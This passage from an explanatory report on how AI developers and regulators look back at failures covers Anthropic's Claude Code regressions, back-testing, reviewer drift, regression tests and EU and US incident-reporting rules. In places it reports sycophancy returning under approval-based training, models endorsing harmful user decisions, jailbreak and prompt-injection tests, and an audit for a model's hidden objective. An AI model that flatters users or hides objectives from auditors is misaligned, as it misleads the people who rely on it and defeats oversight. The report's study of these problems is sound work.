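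In both years, users complained before Anthropic's tests revealed anything, which could mean that the company failed to learn from the 2025 episode. Anthropic said in its 2025 account that early reports had been hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and seven months later it gave almost the same explanation for its slow start. Its tests again did not reproduce something its customers were doing.

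The 2026 problems can also reasonably be seen as a different kind of fault. The 2025 bugs were in the servers and the software that ran the models, while the 2026 problems were in Claude Code, the program around them. A quality test that ran every minute on the servers could not have triggered the caching bug, which required a session to be idle for an hour. The lower effort setting was a choice whose downside Anthropic had measured and misjudged. The company also reacted sooner the second time. In 2025 it opened its investigation weeks after the first complaints, whereas in 2026 it was looking into reports in early March, soon after the first change.

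Repair times do not establish whether the lessons lasted. The 2025 bugs persisted for 30, 8 and about 10 days before the first fix, and the 2026 changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. Six cases are too few to show a trend, and the 34-day case was the effort setting, which Anthropic had to reconsider rather than debug.

Whether the lesson of the 2025 failure lasted depends on how broadly one describes the failure. Anthropic seems to have learned that servers can degrade a model's answers, but it had not yet applied to Claude Code the broader lesson that customers can get worse answers than the company's tests reveal. The broader lesson is more useful because it would have led engineers to test old sessions, default settings and the version that customers actually had. The promise to have more staff use the public version addresses this directly, though staff would also need to work as customers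 do, including taking long breaks.

### Back-testing a remedy

A back-test tries a proposed remedy in the circumstances of a past failure to see whether it would have helped. Anthropic back-tested its code reviewer on the caching bug, which Opus 4.7 found and Opus 4.6 missed. The trial led the company to give the reviewer access to more code.

A single known case is weak evidence for that remedy, since a reviewer that catches only 30% of such bugs would have had a 30% chance of catching this one. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 each caught half of such bugs, independently of each other, there would be a 25% chance that only Opus 4.7 caught a given bug. The published result also doesn't isolate the effect of the extra code, because Anthropic didn't report whether Opus 4.7 could find the bug without it. And the engineers knew which code the reviewer needed because they already knew where the bug was,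 which nobody knows about an undiscovered bug before it causes trouble.

A stronger back-test would mix many harmful changes with many harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer flags 24 of 40 changes that caused incidents and 20 of 400 that did not, which means it catches 60% of harmful changes and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. If one change in 200 is harmful, 10,000 changes include 50 harmful ones. The reviewer would catch 30 of them and raise about 500 false alarms, so engineers would read about 17 false alarms for each harmful change it caught. Checking that many may be worthwhile for changes that affect every customer, but engineers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore them. The test should also leave out bugs whose published repairs could have been in the model's training data.

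### When the reviewers change

Even a good record of failures can mislead if the people who grade them change. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings against a checklist covering nine areas, such as delays, sound quality and conversation structure.

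Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch. Reviewer B joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The uncorrected average score barely rose, by 0.002 standard deviations a month. After correcting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 a month.

A new reviewer changes the average by their share of the recordings multiplied by the difference in strictness. On 10 August B scored 112 of the 260 recordings, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34. So the average rose by only 0.13 from 9 May, when A was still scoring alone, although the agent had improved by about 0.48.

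The researchers could separate the effect of a stricter reviewer from that of a worse agent because both reviewers had scored recordings from the same batches. They could not have done so if B had replaced A completely. Subtracting a constant from all of B's scores would not have corrected for the difference between the reviewers, because B was far stricter than A about delays and only slightly stricter about structure, yet reported fewer critical failures (2.0% of recordings, compared with 5.0% for A). The correction assumes that neither reviewer's standards changed over time and that the mix of interviews stayed comparable, although the share of software jobs rose in the spring.

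The same problem arises when a model does the grading. OpenAI warns that scores in older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, partly because its graders change. To learn whether sycophancy has returned, OpenAI would have to score GPT-5 and its latest model with the same grader.

### Changes that no release explains

The firm made three significant releases of Zara's software in those five months, but the largest jump in the corrected scores came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent release. The jump could have come from an unrecorded change to the settings, a supplier updating a model without changing its name, or a different group of applicants, but the records don't show which.

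Zhang and Esposito used these movements to estimate how long a review stays informative. If P is the uncertainty just after a review, expressed as a variance, and q is the variance that unrecorded changes add each week, the uncertainty after s weeks is P + qs. They estimated a typical weekly movement of 0.086 standard deviations, so q is 0.086², or about 0.0074, and their figures imply a P of about 0.003. The agent's score rose by 0.20 around its largest release. The uncertainty reaches that size when

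s = (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks.

After five weeks without a review, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as that one had happened. The five-week figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks. The formula also assumes that scores change gradually, but they mostly moved in a few jumps. A firm should still repeat its regression tests on a schedule as well as after each release.

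Support tickets provided a check independent of the reviewers. From May to September, the ratio of tickets about interviews to tickets about other technical problems fell by about 10% a month. The number of interview tickets hardly changed, but the number of interviews roughly doubled. This is evidence that the agent improved, though many dissatisfied applicants never file a ticket and the mix of applicants changed over the summer. The tickets do not show that the reviews caused the improvement, since the firm reviewed the agent throughout and no recorded software change cites a reviewer's finding.

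The study also supports keeping human impressions in the process. On a test version of Zara, reviewers' overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely changed. The decline began weeks before the next release, and the fault never reached applicants. GPT-4o's testers were similarly uneasy about a model whose measured results looked good.

### Fixing the last failure and training on approval

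If a team trains a model on its regression tests, the model will probably pass them even if the general fault remains. The team can guard against this by keeping some tests out of training, preferably ones that a different person or program wrote. OpenAI used this method to test GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. To test for sycophancy, a second team could write conversations from a general description of the fault without seeing the first team's examples.

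Testing a new system on other cases as well as old failures also helps show how widely it has improved. In August 2026 OpenAI measured factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as wrong, in other conversations that rely heavily on facts, and on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets, so the improvement extended beyond the flagged conversations.

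Teams may also retire a regression test too early. OpenAI stopped using two older tests of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to take over a model, because recent models nearly always passed. Such tests can no longer show which model is better, but models are supposed to pass a regression test every time. Keeping an old test takes little effort, and a failure on it may be the first sign that a fault has returned.

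Training on user approval can bring sycophancy back even after engineers have removed it. Users' ratings are still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A separate measure of honesty can guard against sycophancy if it can block a release however much users like the new version. Its grader should play no part in training, because a model rewarded for avoiding the flattery one grader detects may learn a kind that grader misses. People could label a random sample of replies, or another company could run its own tests. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat reported that models from both companies showed "concerning forms of sycophancy" and sometimes endorsed harmful decisions by simulated users.

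## Who must look back, and who can check the findings?

Whether anyone must look back at an AI system depends on what the system does and where people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models and published postmortems of their own failures. Waymo had to explain the school-bus fault because US vehicle makers must file a recall report when they find a safety defect.

### Reporting an event or explaining it

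Some laws require a company to report that something happened, and some also require it to find out why. If both duties applied to the phone company, it would have to report that on 3 May its assistant misstated a debt and a customer lost her line. It would also have to trace the cause, look for other customers who got the same answer, and decide what to change.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
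|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The article does not provide for it |
| US medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction that could cause either if it recurred | Manufacturers: 30 days, or 5 working days if the danger needs urgent action. Hospitals: 10 working days | Yes, manufacturers' reports appear in an online database |
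| US automated driving | Companies that make or operate the vehicles | A crash with the automation on, or on shortly before | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser ones | Yes, but companies can ask to withhold the narrative and the software version |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |

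The first row follows the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the official text as of July 2026. The other rows come from Part 803 of the US device regulations, NHTSA's crash-reporting order as amended in June 2025, and SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

Article 73 requires the provider, after reporting, to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities first. This protects evidence that a quick repair could destroy. For example, after OpenAI restored the older GPT-4o, anyone who wanted to study the flattery needed a copy of the withdrawn version.

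US device makers also have to investigate each event they report and evaluate its cause. NHTSA's order requires only the facts of each crash, and a company has to explain only once it decides that it has found a defect. A report under SB 53 gives the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but the report need not give a cause.

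Even a perfect investigation of every reported event would miss some failures. Epic's first sepsis model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan, but staff saw each one as a patient who had become ill, with nothing to suggest that software had failed. Researchers found the pattern only when they compared all patients' scores with their outcomes.

Article 72 of the AI Act comes closer to requiring that kind of study. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers* reproduces the text, which requires providers to actively collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that providers should use this experience to improve their systems and design process. But the analysis only has to establish whether the system still complies with the Act. A sepsis alarm could comply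 and still give doctors no new information, and Article 72 doesn't require providers to compare care with and without the alarm.

### When the EU duties begin

The reporting duty applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. An amending law that took effect a few days earlier kept that date but postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The reporting duty has therefore formally begun before the rules that determine who owes it. A company that sells hiring software could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report before December 2027.

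The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on incident reports, announcing a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans.

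Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption spares companies from redesigning old products, but it also covers the systems with the longest records of use. A hiring tool from 2026 could still be rejecting applicants in 2032, and its maker would have no duty to monitor it. Distribution shift could make its results worse even if nobody changed the design.

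The AI Act also leaves much to other laws. Articles 72 and 73 do not apply to cars. Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already covers injuries. Most ordinary chatbots, including the phone company's assistant, would probably not count as high-risk. However, a separate article requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

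### What practitioners say gets in the way

A legal duty to review a system does not provide the staff or methods to do it well. Practitioners described four main obstacles in the workshops and papers that Rao and colleagues analysed for NIST.

A model's developer often doesn't know how other companies use the model unless they share that information, and those companies cannot see inside the model. Employees who use AI through personal accounts leave no record with their employer. Participants were also unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

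A company has a weak incentive to report an incident because it bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while much of the benefit goes to its competitors and their customers. Participants added that customers may not want to pay for monitoring.

Few people know both the technology and the field in which an organisation uses it. One participant complained that months can pass before an organisation approves a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. By then the supplier may have replaced the model.

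Monitoring has no settled methods, and teams often don't know what to measure or how large a change should prompt action. The correct answers needed to check the system's output may arrive late or never. Participants also asked who is responsible for fixing problems found through monitoring.

The workshop comments are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how common each obstacle is. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, then sorted the comments by theme. The publication gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. More than half of the 157 people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, who may notice different obstacles than staff at companies that run AI systems.

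### The case for and against self-review

A developer that reviews its own system has an interest in the result, and it can mislead readers without publishing a false number. Suppose a company compares two versions of its system on 20 measures, and the two perform equally well. By chance, the newer version will look slightly better on about ten of them. If the company reports only those ten, every figure will be accurate, but readers will wrongly conclude that the system improved.

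*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how US government agencies have graded themselves. The Department of Homeland Security runs a system that flags travellers and cargo as potential threats. In a business case for maintaining it, the department reported beating its target on every measure, including the system's uptime, the value of drugs seized and the number of travellers denied boarding. None of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms, and the figure for denied boardings would have improved if the system had wrongly stopped more people from flying.

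One argument for having developers review their own systems is that outsiders often can't find the cause of a failure. Engineers traced the caching bug in Claude Code, for example, using internal records that users did not have. Rao and colleagues cite a test in which teams tried to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, but it fits the Claude Code case. A developer can also withdraw a faulty version within hours, before an outside auditor has been hired.

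Developers are best placed to search for causes. Outsiders are more useful for checking decisions that a developer's interests could affect, such as what to count as a failure, which cases to leave out, and whether a repair worked. They need less access for this than to find the cause themselves, but they do need the original records, because a finished report won't show which cases the developer left out.

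### Four ways for outsiders to check

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts reviewers by their access to the system. Internal teams have "white-box" access, which includes the model's internals and training data. Trusted auditors usually have "grey-box" access to documents and controlled tests, and regulators have at least that much. Most researchers and users have "black-box" access, so they can only enter requests and study the answers. The table compares the ways an outsider might check a company's findings.

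| Route | What the outsider can use | What remains hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated access | Internal records, staff and the system itself, under legal powers | Anything the company never recorded |
| Independent auditors | Documents, controlled tests and perhaps samples of use | Whatever the contract excludes |
| Shared summaries | Counts and descriptions of real use | Whether they match the underlying conversations |
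| Public data | Crash lists, court records, donated chats, reports from affected people | Cases that nobody published, and often the exposure |

The EU's AI Office now has strong legal powers over systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI in very large online platforms, with exceptions such as policing. The office can order a company to explain its system and preserve records, enter its premises, copy its data, question its staff and appoint independent auditors. It must publish its decisions on whether a company broke the rules, including the company's name and any penalty. But the office cannot recover logs that a company never kept, and it needs enough skilled people to use what it obtains. Ho and colleagues report that the US Treasury, with more than 100,000 staff, has fewer than five full-time employees dedicated to evaluation.

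Independent auditors can add staff and expertise, but they may depend on the company that hires them. Ho and colleagues argue that independent audits are more truthful, and cite a field experiment on factory pollution in India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their outside auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned other outside auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution. Both groups came from outside the factories, so the improvement must have come from how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked. An AI company that picks its own auditor could have the same problem.

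Contracts can also prevent buyers from checking a product. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost signed an AI product licence banning any "test or review" of the product. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. US government guidance from 2025 requires federal agencies' AI contracts to allow regular monitoring and independent evaluation, but a later administration could withdraw the guidance. Ho and colleagues want Congress or the White House budget office to declare bans on evaluation unenforceable in contracts for systems that affect people's rights or safety. They accept that compulsory evaluation could slow adoption if it becomes mere paperwork, but expect it to help good products by making companies compete on results.

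Sharing summaries instead of conversations exposes less private information, but the outside teams in Anthropic's pilot could not read any of the conversations to check the summaries. Researchers who use public data don't have to rely on the company in this way. Anyone can rerun an analysis of WildChat, for example, though its users are not typical of a company's current customers.

### When both sides are right about the data

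People who examine the same records can still disagree. Vadlamani and colleagues discuss COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

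Invented numbers show how both claims can be true:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 50, of whom 30 reoffend | 10, of whom 6 reoffend |
| Labelled low-risk | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 90, of whom 18 reoffend |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 20 of 60, or 33% | 4 of 76, or 5% |

The risk labels mean the same in both groups, since 60% of defendants labeled high-risk and 20% of those labeled low-risk reoffend in each. Yet people in group A who will not reoffend are about six times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in the other group. More data would not settle which measure of fairness a court should use. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to have a measurable specification before they start, and they note that safety is much less clearly defined than fairness. If the developer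 writes the specification alone, even an independent auditor may check the wrong thing.

### Privacy, trade secrets and lawsuits

The best argument against opening records to outsiders is that the records contain private information. Users tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and removing names may not protect them, because times and details can identify a person. Rao and colleagues also cite work showing that a company may need consent to share activity logs, and that its contracts with business customers may forbid it. These are strong reasons not to publish conversations, but they apply much less to totals. The phone company could publish the number of misstated debts for each month and software version, along with the number of conversations, without exposing any customer.

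Trade secrecy and security justify limits on who sees the details. A rival could copy a training method from a thorough postmortem, and an attacker could exploit a weakness that engineers have not yet repaired. The risk from attackers largely ends with the repair, so it justifies delaying publication but not withholding the details permanently. Neither risk is a good reason to refuse access to a regulator or an auditor who is bound to confidentiality.

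Legal liability is hard to reconcile with disclosure. If a frank postmortem can become evidence in a lawsuit, lawyers will advise engineers to write less, and the company may learn less from its own failures. But a person harmed by an AI system can rarely prove what it did without the company's records, and other companies may repeat a mistake they never hear about.

US accident investigation offers a compromise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its conclusions about the cause of a crash, but the law bars its final reports as evidence in suits for damages, while allowing its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's analysis of the cause out of such suits while leaving logs, dates and software versions available to the court. Injured people would then have to pay their own experts to establish the cause again. The NTSB also runs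 its own investigations, so its record does not show whether a company investigating itself would be equally frank.
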